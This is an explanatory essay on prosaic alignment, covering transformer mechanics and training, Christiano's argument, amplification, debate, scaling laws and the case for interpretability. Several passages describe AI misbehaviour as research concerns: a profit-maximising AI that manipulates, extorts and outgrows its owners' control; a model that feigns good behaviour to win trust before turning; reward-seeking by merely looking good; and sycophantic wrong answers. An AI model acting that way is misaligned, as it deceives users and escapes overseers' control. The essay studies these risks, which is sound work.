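# Prosaic alignment: whether scaled-up transformers could become general AI, and whether that makes understanding them a safety priority

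## How transformer models are made and why they are hard to read

Prosaic alignment is research on how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI) if people build it by extending existing methods. AGI here means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and aligning a system means making it pursue what its developers or users intend. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the field should prepare for this case. The transformer, the neural network design used in today's leading language models, appeared a year later. Other researchers then argued that if scaled-up transformers may become AGI, finding out how they work inside should be a safety priority. Evaluating that argument requires knowing roughly what a transformer computes and why the people who train one cannot simply look up how it works.

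Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed the transformer for machine translation, where it beat the best earlier systems and took much less time to train. It then spread far beyond translation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says it became dominant because developers can train it on many processors in parallel and the internet supplies enormous amounts of text for training. Neither reason depends on the design being easy to understand.

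### One sentence through a transformer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, shows why prediction is harder than it looks with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", but a model that used only the word just before the verb, the singular "cabinet", would favour "is".

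The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Here, there is roughly one token per word. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In the 2017 model, each vector had 512 entries. At this point, the vector for "cabinet" contains no information about keys.

Attention changes that. An attention head, one of several small units working side by side, multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "cabinet", the head compares the query there with the key of each token so far, "cabinet" included. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), scaled down by the square root of d, the length of the lists:

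score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the scores are 3 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" and 0 for each of the other three tokens. The shares are then about .78 for "keys", .11 for "cabinet" and .04 for each of the others. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, so most of what arrives at "cabinet" comes from "keys". If the value vector for "keys" encodes that the word is plural, that information is now at the position where the model has to predict the verb.

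A feedforward layer comes next and processes each position separately. In the 2017 model, it expanded the 512 numbers at each position to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero, and compressed the result back to 512. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), roughly speaking, attention mostly moves information between positions, while feedforward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. Attention and feedforward layers together make up one block. According to Jurafsky and Martin, large models stack from 12 to 96 or more blocks.

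No layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way, the vector at the top of the stack is therefore a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + everything the attention layers added + everything the feedforward layers added

In the early blocks this running total mostly represents the current token. Near the top it usually represents the next one.

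Finally, the model compares the last position's vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. For our sentence, a good model should give "are" a clearly higher probability than "is". The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again, and a chatbot produces everything it writes by repeating these steps. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of .44 and "the" has .33. Once "all" is appended, the probability of "the" rises to .77.

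Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a model's weights and its activations. The weights are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. The activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights for a particular input, including the queries and keys, the shares, and the running totals. Confusingly, the literature calls the shares "attention weights", though they are activations. Weights and activations together are the model's internals. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a conversation changes only the context and the activations, so whatever the model picked up from it is lost when it ends.

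At the sizes used in 2017, one block has about three million weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Reading them aloud at one per second would take almost 13,000 years and would reveal very little about how the model works.

### How developers train one

Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. The measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "all" was correct and had .44, the loss is 0.82; at .90 it would have been 0.11. The algorithm works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly that way. Then it does the same again, over trillions of tokens.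 (Fitted formulas called scaling laws predict how far the loss falls as models, data and computation grow.)

Nobody has to label which parts of the training text involve grammar, arithmetic or other kinds of knowledge. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes some literary history, so adjusting the weights to lower the loss tends to teach the model both. It also tends to teach the model things nobody intended. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "The professor said that" is followed by "he", and a model trained on enough sentences like that may come to associate professors only with men.

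A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a request. When someone asked an early GPT model from OpenAI to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers fix this first with instruction tuning, which is further next-token training on examples of instructions followed by suitable responses.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole responses, the responses are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In one version, the scores are based on preferences, which people or another model give by comparing two responses and marking the better one. Jurafsky and Martin observe that many preferred answers in such datasets are poor, but that training on them seems to help anyway as long as they are better than the rejected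 ones. In one example adapted from a published dataset, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the preferred answer claims that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies.

In the other version, a program scores the answers to tasks where they can be checked. Mathematics is the standard case. The score reflects only what the program can test. If the task is to write an essay on aluminium cans with more than 30 sentences and three set keywords, the program can count the sentences and look for the keywords, but it doesn't assess the essay's quality.

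Developers also use training on checkable tasks to get models to produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Each token the model writes goes back into its input, so the written steps can carry intermediate results forward, which helps on problems that take several steps. But a chain of thought is part of the model's output, and rewarding the right final answer does not test whether the written steps match the computation that produced that answer.

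To turn the model into an agent, developers let it generate commands as well as prose. Other software runs each command and adds the result to the text. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the model was asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was designed for. The model searched for the remote and found the program, Front Row. Its search for "Front Row" failed, so it tried "Front Row (software)", and from that page it answered that the keyboard function keys can control the program. The model is still predicting tokens, but other software now acts on some of them, so a bad continuation from an agent with access to a bank account can transfer money.

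### Grown software and written software

Compare one line of an ordinary program:

`if order_total > 50: shipping = 0`

A programmer wrote this rule so that large orders would ship free. Anyone who wonders why a customer paid no postage can find and read it. They can also change 50 to 60 and have a good idea of what will happen.

The developers of a transformer write code that fixes the architecture (how many blocks, how large the matrices), selects the data, defines the loss or reward and carries out the updates. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." For example, the code contains no rule for choosing "are" over "is". Training put whatever procedure the model uses for this into the weights, and no person wrote or approved it.

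In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compares making a model to growing a plant. The gardener's choice of species, water and trellis roughly determines where the plant grows, but not its exact shape. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has a large stake in research on model internals, and the essay calls for more of that research. It is fairly careful not to overstate how little developers know. They understand the general principles, as people do with economies or snowflakes, but they generally can't say precisely why a model summarising a financial document chose one word over another.

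Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every number in the computation, change any of them and run it again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The model is still hard to read because the numbers come without labels. Labelling each neuron (one entry in a layer's activations) with a single concept mostly fails, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Training does nothing to discourage this, because making the computation easier for a person to follow neither lowers the pretraining loss nor raises the reward in reinforcement learning.

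Although transformers are hard to read, researchers have found structure in them. Some attention heads link direct objects to their verbs, and others link pronouns to the people they stand for, even though nobody programmed the models with grammar. Barez and colleagues consider the transformer unusually suited to analysis because its parts are modular and its running total is a sum that researchers can split into contributions.

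### AGI, alignment and interpretability

AGI is a stronger notion than "general-purpose AI", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Current chatbots meet that description. AGI also requires human-level performance, and definitions differ on what that means. The standard could be an ordinary adult or a leading specialist, and Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" goes well beyond matching people. The tasks could be paid work, anything a person can do by thinking, or physical work as well. Some definitions are based on what a system can do now, others on how well it learns something new. A model that outscores specialists on exams but retains nothing between conversations could meet a definition based on performance and fail one that requires lasting learning.

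Measurement is another source of disagreement. Kearns treats a capability such as mathematical reasoning the way psychologists treat a personality trait, as something that nobody observes directly and that tests measure imperfectly. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score sharply. If it is this hard to establish that a model can do mathematics, it will be harder to establish that it can do nearly all intellectual work, and two researchers could accept every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

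Alignment also has wider and narrower senses. Jurafsky and Martin define it as getting language models to avoid harm by acting in line with human needs and values, but call the concept "very underspecified", since people's values conflict. The narrower sense, pursuing what developers or users intend, sets that conflict aside without resolving it, because a system could do exactly what its user intends while the user intends something terrible. Some errors, such as a slip in long division, reflect a lack of skill rather than a failure of alignment. A model that answers a neutral question correctly, but gives the wrong answer when the user seems to prefer it, has a different problem. Developers often call the preference stage of training "preference alignment", but a model that has gone through this procedure isn't necessarily aligned.

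Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internals. Its mechanistic branch looks for the actual steps of the computation. Barez and colleagues require this work to examine the internals themselves and to back its causal claims by intervening on them. In the cabinet example, a researcher might find a head that, at "cabinet", draws mostly on "keys". This correlation suggests that the head matters for the verb, but to show that it does, the researcher has to remove the head's contribution, run the sentence again, and check whether "are" is still more likely than "is". If it is, either another part of the model can do the same job or the head was doing something else.

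## Christiano's argument from prosaic AGI

Christiano published the essay *Prosaic AI alignment* in November 2016, while he was a doctoral student. He thought people might already know what powerful AI would look like, and not knowing was a common reason for putting off work on alignment. If developers could build AGI with existing methods, alignment researchers had something definite to work on, and if they couldn't make progress on it, that was already a problem. Christiano (2018) reprinted the essay in *Iterated Amplification* as part of his statement of the problem his research programme aimed to solve.

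### What "prosaic" means

Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour but that people build without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. "Prosaic" describes how the system is built, not how capable it is. Much of the essay is about superhuman systems.

He gave a more concrete recipe in a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Developers choose an objective, a way of scoring behaviour, and a very broad class of models, such as every possible setting of the weights in a huge neural network. Then they run an algorithm that searches this class for a model with a good score. Transformer training fits the recipe, with the loss as the objective and a very large number of small adjustments to the weights as the search.

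Christiano put the chance that people will build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and knew of no convincing argument against it. He thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with lots of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. He also guessed that someone asked in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on the same cluster of learning methods. This is weak evidence, because he already knew which methods had done well by 2016. He told 80,000 Hours that hindsight is hazardous here and that he would defer to people who did research at the time.

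Christiano wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of alignment research even though he put its probability only at "more than 10%". He expected any AGI to use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would be useful even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic. He also thought that AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and that alignment work matters most in that case. He guessed that an hour of work is perhaps ten times more important if AGI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because many more people will have worked on the problem by the later date and one more hour will add less.

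If the chance of AGI within 15 years is 20%, and work counts ten times as much in that case, the early case has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. About 70% of the expected value of an hour's work then comes from the early case. The 20% is in line with Christiano's later forecasts. In 2021 he said on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that there was a 5–10% chance within ten years, and about a 25% chance within twenty, of AI that does most of what people do much faster and then takes over most jobs. The factor of ten is much less certain. If it were two, the early case would supply only a third of the value.

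### Whether building AGI would teach people to align it

Christiano's main example is a company run not by human managers but by software trained with reinforcement learning to maximise profit. If the software were very capable, it could make widgets more cheaply than its human competitors. It could also become better than them at influencing governments, manipulating people and extorting money, since all of these can raise profits. The shareholders may do well while they control the computers and the reward signal, and the law can restrain the software while it is weak. But if it becomes much more powerful than its owners and the police, neither form of control is reliable, and it was never trained to serve the shareholders' interests. Christiano complained that people knew how to train a system to maximise something easy to calculate, such as profit, but not how to train one to work out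 what they wanted and do it.

Developers could agree to deploy only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage. If the unrestricted systems were powerful enough, a few defectors might quickly overtake everyone else. Christiano thought people would probably cope with this, but that the chance of a really bad outcome was still unreasonably high.

Christiano agreed that people who built prosaic AGI would learn something about how to align it along the way. They would find out which architecture works and how to train it, and they would have a real system to experiment on, which might make alignment research several times more efficient. But he didn't think this would supply what alignment research lacked. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and a lot of tuning,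 but nobody could write code for the leading alignment proposals or even say which experiments to run first. By definition, building prosaic AGI reveals no fundamentally new ideas, so he saw no reason to expect it to close that gap.

This last step is too quick, because the definition rules out new ideas about how intelligence works, but experiments on powerful systems could still give people new ideas about alignment. Christiano later allowed for some of this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), where he said he expected more powerful systems to provide evidence on how far simple oversight works and on whether an AI will behave well just to gain people's trust and then turn on them. He also noted that many machine learning researchers expect to solve such problems as they come up.

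The best test so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version of preference training in which people compare a model's responses. It partly answers Christiano's complaint, because the reward now depends on what people prefer and nobody has to write a formula for it. But people who had set out to work on alignment developed the method; it didn't result simply from building bigger models. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel credits Christiano with leading its invention at OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team. It then became a standard part of building chatbots. Much of the original problem remains, since a system can earn a high score by producing something that only looks good to the person judging it. Christiano had told 80,000 Hours that it is easy to train a system to get users to press a button saying that it did well, and that this is different from getting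 it to help them.

AGI might also do the alignment research itself. One reply in *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a forum discussion held after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, proposed secretly building a superhuman successor and asking it to predict the most cited AI safety papers of the 2050s. Researchers would check the papers rigorously and build safe AGI from them. If this worked, it would be a very large exception to Christiano's claim. But the papers would be hard to check, because they would come from a system that nobody had yet aligned and that had more knowledge than the reviewers.

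So the strong claim that building AGI teaches nothing useful about alignment is probably false. The weaker claim, that developers won't learn enough unless some people work on alignment deliberately, fits the record so far. The case for studying transformers depends only on the weaker claim.

### Starting before the details are known

Even someone who accepts all this might prefer to wait until the design of AGI is clearer. Christiano gave an upper limit on what they would gain. Take the worst case, in which every possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and let p be the probability of the likeliest design. Then:

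greatest speed-up from knowing the design in advance = 1 / p

Suppose there are four possible designs, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A researcher who spends a year on the most likely one has a 0.4 chance of working on the right one, so the year produces 0.4 years of useful work on average. If the researcher knew the right design in advance, the whole year would be useful, so knowing speeds the work up by at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. The gain is smaller if some of the work applies to more than one design.

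One reader objected that the formula should use the least likely design. If a whole field divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities and the design with probability 0.1 turns out to be right, only a tenth of the effort was useful, and knowing in advance would have made the work ten times faster. Christiano answered that he meant the average value of the first unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design. The limit of 2.5 is therefore an average, and he agreed that someone who picks the wrong design might achieve far less.

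It also assumes that the right design is on the list, which is much easier to defend for prosaic AGI than for AGI in general. And it leaves out the benefit of having a system to experiment on. That benefit is probably larger for interpretability than for the work Christiano had in mind, since transformers didn't exist in 2016 and nobody could examine how they represent concepts.

### The methods Christiano had in mind

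Christiano's essay mentions neither transformers nor interpretability. He assumed that superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because he thought that extending other methods beyond human performance would take new ideas. Language models complicate this assumption, since pretraining teaches them to imitate human text. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that imitation explains most of the competence of today's language models and also makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from them. On this view, future AI will depend on reinforcement learning and will lose that advantage. If so, Christiano's worry applies less to the early chatbots than to later systems, and the recent use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning is a step towards such systems.

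Christiano's own programme centred on iterated amplification, a way to supervise a system that is becoming more capable than its supervisor. At the start, a person is smarter than the AI and can judge its work directly. Once the AI has comparable abilities, the person uses several copies of it as assistants. To judge a plan for a power station, for example, the person might have one copy check the cooling calculations and another compare the design with past accidents. Developers then train the AI on the team's judgements, put copies of the improved AI into the team, and repeat. Christiano hoped that the team would always stay ahead of the AI in training and that each round would preserve alignment. By the end the person does very little, so a flaw from an early round could be hard to catch later.

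Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei developed a related proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which of them won. The proposal depends on honesty being the best way to win. Christiano hoped that this would be true in more and more cases as the debaters and the judge had longer to think, but told 80,000 Hours that it was "not obvious at all". In practice, human judgements are also expensive, so developers would have to train models to stand in for the judge most of the time, and the AI of 2018 could barely hold an interesting debate.

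He was fairly open about his uncertainty, and in *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible, while Christiano told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. Amplification remains unfinished. In the forum discussion *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, a reader noticed that Christiano seemed to have moved on to a different approach by 2021, and amplification is described there as a research direction that still lacks a satisfactory algorithm.

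Prosaic alignment was broader than Christiano's own programme. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares schemes that all assume current machine learning, including amplification and debate. Some also rely on tools for looking inside models. In one, "microscope AI", people train a model and study what it has learned without ever letting it act. By 2019, Christiano was optimistic about interpretability as one of several ways to catch a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. He saw it as support for the training schemes, and other people argued that it was a priority in its own right.

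### Hard cases for "no new ideas"

Counting inventions doesn't settle how new an idea must be before AGI built on it stops being prosaic. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, lists the landmark discoveries behind current language models, and three of them came after Christiano's essay: the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. If each counted as a fundamentally new idea, even today's chatbots would not be prosaic, and the term would be useless.

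Christiano's own test is more forgiving. He told 80,000 Hours to imagine that AI researchers hand over a black box that takes inputs and produces outputs. People score the outputs, and the box adjusts to get better scores. As long as a new system fits this description, most of its details don't matter to him, even if machine learning researchers consider it very different from what they were building in 2018. He cares about whether the existing alignment methods still apply.

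Reasoning that a model learns through reinforcement learning easily counts as prosaic, since that is the kind of training Christiano's essay was about.

Memory is harder to classify. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* separates a pure neural network from a network combined with something else, such as a search procedure or a random-access memory, and argues that AGI may need types of information processing that a pure network handles badly. If the addition is a file in which an agent keeps notes between conversations, the weights stay fixed and the notes are just more input, so the system is still prosaic, though it is no longer only a transformer. Now suppose the weights keep changing as the system works, which is one form of continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment). The black-box description still fits, since the system is adjusting to get better scores.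 But the system a company approved in January would be different by June, so an alignment method that assumes a finished model would no longer be enough. This is a borderline case by Christiano's test, because only some of the old methods would still work.

The strangest case, an architecture invented by an AI, may not be far-fetched. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer was, and suggesting that people use AI to look for it. Issawiki's page *Prosaic AI* separates the claim that humans will make no conceptual breakthrough before AGI from the claim that there is no breakthrough to make. If an AI makes the breakthrough, the first claim can be true while the second is false. People would then have built AGI by prosaic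 means, but it would contain a new idea about intelligence that possibly none of them understood. If developers still trained the new design by scoring its outputs, Christiano's methods might apply to it without much change.

A new architecture could set back interpretability much more than amplification or debate. Those two methods work mainly through a system's inputs and outputs, so Christiano could ignore the architecture. But a new design might not have the attention heads that some interpretability researchers study. AGI could therefore be prosaic by his test and still make much of the existing research on transformer internals obsolete.

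### From prosaic AGI to the case for interpretability

People later attached two other ideas to the word "prosaic". One is the scaling hypothesis, the claim that applying more computation, data and parameters to simple learning methods is enough to produce general intelligence. The post that opened the GPT-3-era discussion on feasibility assumed that scaling would keep working and that large companies would invest heavily in it, and concluded that AGI would most likely be prosaic. That inference is reasonable, but AGI could also be prosaic if scaling alone failed, for example if it needed a memory system, several new training stages and ten years of ordinary engineering.

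Christiano was looking for methods that would still work when the system is smarter than the people supervising it, so by prosaic alignment he meant more than making today's chatbots behave. Today's models are useful to experiment on, but getting a chatbot to refuse rude requests counts as progress on his problem only if the method has some chance of working on much more capable systems. Some people in the same period used the term differently, for work on any system short of superintelligence.

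GPT-3 also made a new argument natural. If very powerful AI turns out to be a much larger descendant of GPT-3 with some reinforcement learning added, then understanding how models like GPT-3 work is a way to start understanding it now. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Scaled-up transformers may become AGI.
2. Building them will not by itself show people how to align them.
3. Behavioural testing, which judges a model from its outputs alone, is not enough to establish that it is aligned.
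4. Researchers can read the internals of these models well enough to be useful.
5. What they learn will carry over to later models, and will come in time to matter.

The conclusion is that learning how transformers work inside should be a safety priority.

Christiano argued for the second premise and for a broader version of the first, since prosaic AGI need not be a transformer. The other three premises are additions to his argument. Someone could accept everything in the 2016 essay and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they expect amplification to work without anyone looking inside the model.

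Calling interpretability a priority also means comparing it with other safety work. A funder who can pay for ten more researchers could put them on interpretability, debate, better behavioural tests or security, and the premises don't establish that interpretability is the best choice. That depends partly on how many people already work on each. Christiano's argument about timing relied on diminishing returns, which also apply here, because the tenth person in a small field will usually add more than the thousandth in a large one.

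The premises could justify a lot of work even if they aren't all very likely. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Christiano argued for making prosaic AGI the field's largest focus while claiming only that its chance was above 10%. But a funder would also have to estimate the chances that the alternatives' premises hold before deciding where the ten researchers should go. Debate, for example, works only if honest arguments tend to win and human judges can follow them.

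## Reasons to think scaled-up transformers could become general

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% before the transformer existed, so he had only the general record of machine learning to go on. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how much transformers improve when developers make them larger. The case for the first premise, that scaled-up transformers may become AGI, begins with those measurements.

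### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of text. The loss followed a power law, a smooth curve on which each doubling of scale cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data, cut it by about 5%. Some of the trends held over a ten-millionfold range. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. These results suggested that developers could make progress by scaling up the existing design. The curves showed no sign of flattening, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten eventually, before the loss reaches zero.

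Kaplan's group also advised developers with ten times the computation to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a large range of tasks. Hoffmann's group attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's group using the same training schedule however much text a model saw.

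Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

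The constants they published, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, so the fitting program stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The uncorrected fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used. The correction therefore strengthened the main advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it again.

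Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so making both the model and the text ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation. Here is what the corrected formula predicts if someone does this to Chinchilla:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| B/D^β | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
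| Loss | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

A hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only 4.4% (6.0% with the original unrounded constants), which looks like a very poor improvement for so much computation. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%.

But training can't remove most of the loss. The part it can remove falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. Small gains per token also multiply over a passage, so over 100 tokens the larger model typically gives the real text a probability more than 6,000 times higher than the smaller model does.

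The value of E is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a perfect predictor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that other ways of fitting the Chinchilla data predicted held-out results better than this formula. The formula is good evidence that loss keeps falling smoothly over the range people have tested, but weaker evidence about how close any model is to E. It also doesn't measure intelligence.

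### From predicting text to general intelligence

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, explains how scaling could lead to general AI. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once people have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, in which AGI needs the right algorithms and researchers must find them piece by piece, though each piece may then scale.

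The argument for the strong version starts from the premise that predicting people's writing well requires some grasp of the subjects they write about, such as physics, money, grudges and dinner.

A model learns the easy patterns early. Someone guessing characters at random needs 8 bits to correct each guess. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and roughly how often spaces come, reduces this to about 5. Learning which words exist and which go together reduces it to below 3. Branwen estimated that people need about 0.7, and thought that closing the last part of the gap must depend on harder things, such as keeping track of who is dead. These come up too rarely to affect the average much. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" for "Janelle", instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character.

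A model could also lower its loss by memorising, but Branwen argues that this eventually becomes less efficient than learning general procedures. Storing a few sums takes less space than storing a procedure for addition, but the internet contains so many that the procedure takes less space. If scaling continues until a model predicts text as well as people do, it can do anything that people do in writing.

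The claim about memorising is plausible, at least for arithmetic. The claim that the remaining error comes mostly from reasoning is less secure, because some of that error comes from birthdays, part numbers and the names of minor characters, and a model could use its extra capacity to memorise those. Branwen raised this worry himself, and also feared that there might not be enough text or that the architecture might stop improving. He wrote that the whole argument had long felt "too much like a magic trick".

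GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that scaled-up transformers could become general. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen wrote that it had halved the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, but he compared a figure in bits with one in nats, the unit that scaling laws use. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this strengthens his case, because a smaller improvement in prediction came with the new ability. It also makes the effects of the next improvement harder to predict.

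### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already made a broader argument from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that computation gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available shortly after a typical research project ends. But researchers plan as if the amount were constant, which leaves building in their own knowledge as nearly the only way to improve a system. This helps for a while, until general methods that can use the extra computation, above all search and learning, overtake it. Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay list chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Sutton expected this pattern to continue because he thought the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He concluded that people should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity and let the machine discover it.

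The history is good evidence against designing intelligence by hand. It is much weaker evidence for transformers in particular, because Sutton's argument would favour any design that made better use of computation. Pretraining on text also fits his argument awkwardly, because it is a general learning method but learns from an enormous store of human knowledge.

Cheaper hardware explains only part of the recent growth in training computation. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, while spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times. Together these have increased the computation in the largest training runs roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the Chinchilla example takes a little over three years, but only if investors keep paying.

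Genewein and colleagues add better algorithms as a third factor, which cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements. On these figures, algorithms contribute at least as much as spending. This counts against a literal reading of the strong scaling hypothesis but barely weakens the case for prosaic AGI.

### What a lower loss buys

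An early sceptic accepted the scaling laws but doubted what enthusiasts concluded from them. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* starts its account of the enthusiasts' argument with "Loss scaling will continue", but predicts that larger models will write text that sounds more like reasoning without being smart in any way that GPT-2 was not.

Loss is a good measure of ability when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size or architecture. The rule doesn't apply when the data differ, and it doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss. In earlier work the paper cites, as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On some of the others, larger models got worse,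 or got worse and then better.

The most disputed cases are "emergent" abilities, which smaller models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. GPT-3 improved smoothly on most tasks as OpenAI increased its size, but jumped on addition, subtraction and symbol substitution. Some researchers took such jumps as a sign that scale could produce new abilities without warning. Others replied that the jumps came from how people scored the tests. As early as 2022, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* objected that the GPT-3 jumps were not really discontinuous.

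A ten-step task that earns a point only if every step is right illustrates the scoring explanation. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time passes 0.6% of the tests. At 80% per step it passes 11%, and at 95% it passes 60%. Accuracy per step rises steadily, but the test score stays near zero and then jumps. A score that gave credit for each step would show no jump.

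Lourie and colleagues report that better metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. Who is right may not matter much for the question of generality. An agent that must complete 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step and 90% of the time at 99.9%. To the user, a system that mostly failed last year now mostly works. That change is real even if the underlying improvement was smooth, although someone measuring the right quantity might have predicted it.

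### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, and developers have since found other ways to turn computation into ability. For example, they can scale up reinforcement learning by giving a model more problems and more attempts at each. How well this works depends heavily on pretraining. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and the model will learn nothing. If it succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. An improvement in pretraining that barely lowers the loss could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works at all.

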